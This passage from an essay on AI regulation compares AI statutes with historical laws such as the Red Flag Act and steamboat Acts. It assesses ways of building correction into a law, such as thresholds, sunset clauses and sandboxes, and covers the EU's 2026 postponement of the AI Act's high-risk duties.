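Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, now known as the Red Flag Act, had the opposite fault. Somebody carrying a red flag had to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle, and the speed limit was four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons. The same rules applied to the one-ton motor cars that arrived two decades later, and Parliament did not repeal them until 1896. A member named Ayrton foresaw one side effect during the debate. He said that slower engines would obstruct traffic more, and that ten miles an hour might be better than two in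 London.

Many writers have claimed that Britain lost its early lead in making cars because of the Act. Lindsey repeats the claim but says in a footnote that proving it is beyond the article's scope. To prove it, a historian would have to show what British engineers would have built without the Act, and rule out other reasons for the success of French and German firms.

Analogies like these can show that a certain kind of failure is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens, because writers choose famous failures and leave out laws that worked quietly. They also support opposite lessons, since the steamboat example favors precise rules and a strong agency, while the red flag example favors avoiding precise rules for a technology that is still changing. The comparison with AI is weakest on how lawmakers learn, because Congress found out what was wrong with its steamboat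 laws through frequent explosions, and nobody wants to rely on AI catastrophes to correct a statute.

None of these statutes contained an effective way of correcting itself. Congress took 14 years to replace the first steamboat Act and 19 to replace the second. The red flag rules lasted 31 years, and the gap in the drug law lasted 32.

### Correction by design

Legislators can build correction into a statute from the start.

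| Device | Side effects it can catch | How fast | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated threshold | Powerful models that escape, or small firms that the law covers by accident | Months | The agency extends its own reach |
| Mandatory review | Whatever the reviewers have to measure | A year or more, plus the time to amend the law | Reviews become a formality |
| Sunset clause | Any that become visible before the expiry date | Years | A useful law lapses |
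| Regulatory sandbox | Duties that are unworkable or conflict with other laws | Months, for the firms taking part | Officials grow too close to those firms |
| Incident data | Gaps in the law's coverage | Days for officials, a year or more for the public | Firms report less, or define incidents narrowly |

A threshold needs frequent adjustment. If the computing needed for the same ability halves every 16 months, the rate Reason Foundation gives, developers will need only an eighth as much after four years. California's legislature has to pass each change itself, but in the EU the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects.

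SB 1047 shows how hard it is to delegate the right amount. Ball feared a regulator that could lower the fine-tuning threshold at will. Lindsey criticises the final bill for delegating too little. From 2027, an agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost condition, so it could have exempted models but not covered cheaper ones. A legislature could avoid both problems by letting the agency move a threshold within a set range, say a factor of ten either way, and having elected members decide the list of risks.

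Dickinson and Frazier want a statute that mandates reviews to state who conducts them, what the reviewers measure and which findings lead to repeal or revision. Kolt and colleagues note that the main AI frameworks do not specify what information should trigger a change, but they see some advantage in this because nobody can list every contingency beforehand. The two positions are compatible if the statute names a few things that reviewers must always measure and lets them add others. For the side effects of SB 53, the required measures could include hours spent on compliance, release dates inside and outside California, and the number of new developers, none of which appear in incident reports.

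A *sunset clause* makes a statute expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier like it because supporters then have to produce evidence that the law works. This suits laws against common harms, such as workplace injuries. But ten years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that a law against catastrophes is working, so a legislature that insisted on proof would probably let a good law lapse. It would be fairer to ask at renewal whether companies had run the tests they promised and what this had cost.

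They also propose a *sunrise clause*, under which duties begin only when officials can enforce them. Illinois might have used one for its audits, which start before California's register of auditors has to open. But opponents can keep the duties from ever starting by refusing to fund the agency.

In a *regulatory sandbox*, firms test products under official supervision and with temporary relief from some rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions have copied the idea, according to *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026). The AI Act requires member states to set up national sandboxes. Firms are wary of joining, partly because relief under the AI Act may not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the rules on medical devices.

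Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also see a problem in getting evidence from individual firms to the people who can change the rules. A start-up may discover that a documentation duty makes no sense for its product, but the Commission learns little unless somebody collects comparable results from many firms. The experimentalist governance that Sabel and Zeitlin described depends on this step. Sandboxes also miss the firms that never enter the market. For frontier models, relief from safety duties would apply to the products whose failures could do the most damage.

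Officials receive incident data quickly, but the data mainly cover harm and near misses. The July 2026 attack exposed a gap in SB 53's coverage only because the companies involved publicly disclosed an incident they did not have to report.

### Europe postpones its own law

The EU corrected its AI Act by passing another law. The Act's rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, the Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted them in June 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Most high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models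 stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the delay did not weaken the rules on frontier AI.

The official reasons for the postponement were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Kutscher (2025) had already pointed out this kind of dependence in *The EU AI Act*. She describes the Act as entering a "regulatory space" already occupied by companies, standards bodies and existing regulators, each with its own expertise or powers. EU legislators have left technical detail to private standards bodies since 1985. This lets them draw on knowledge they lack, but it also means they can set a deadline for companies without being sure the standards will be ready.

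Eight months is quick compared with the steamboat laws. It was possible because the problem was tied to a specific date and well-organised companies had asked for a postponement. A side effect that falls on people who don't know about it, such as the future customers of a firm that never started, has no such date and no organised group asking for a change.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. This is mostly fair for the high-risk duties, since a duty that was too demanding in 2026 will still be too demanding in 2027. But legislators who reopen a statute to fix one thing can change anything else in it, and these amendments did more than change dates. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The AI Office can now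 carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for continuing infringements. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), Parliament also added bans that were not in the Commission's proposal, on systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The correction also has side effects. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money early, while those that gambled on a delay saved it, and both will remember this before the next deadline. To discourage further gambling, legislators set fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards appear. But they kept a rule, described in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes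 significantly. A company with new recruitment software in autumn 2027 will therefore have a good reason to launch it before 2 December and then avoid significant design changes, even if the software turns out to treat some applicants unfairly.
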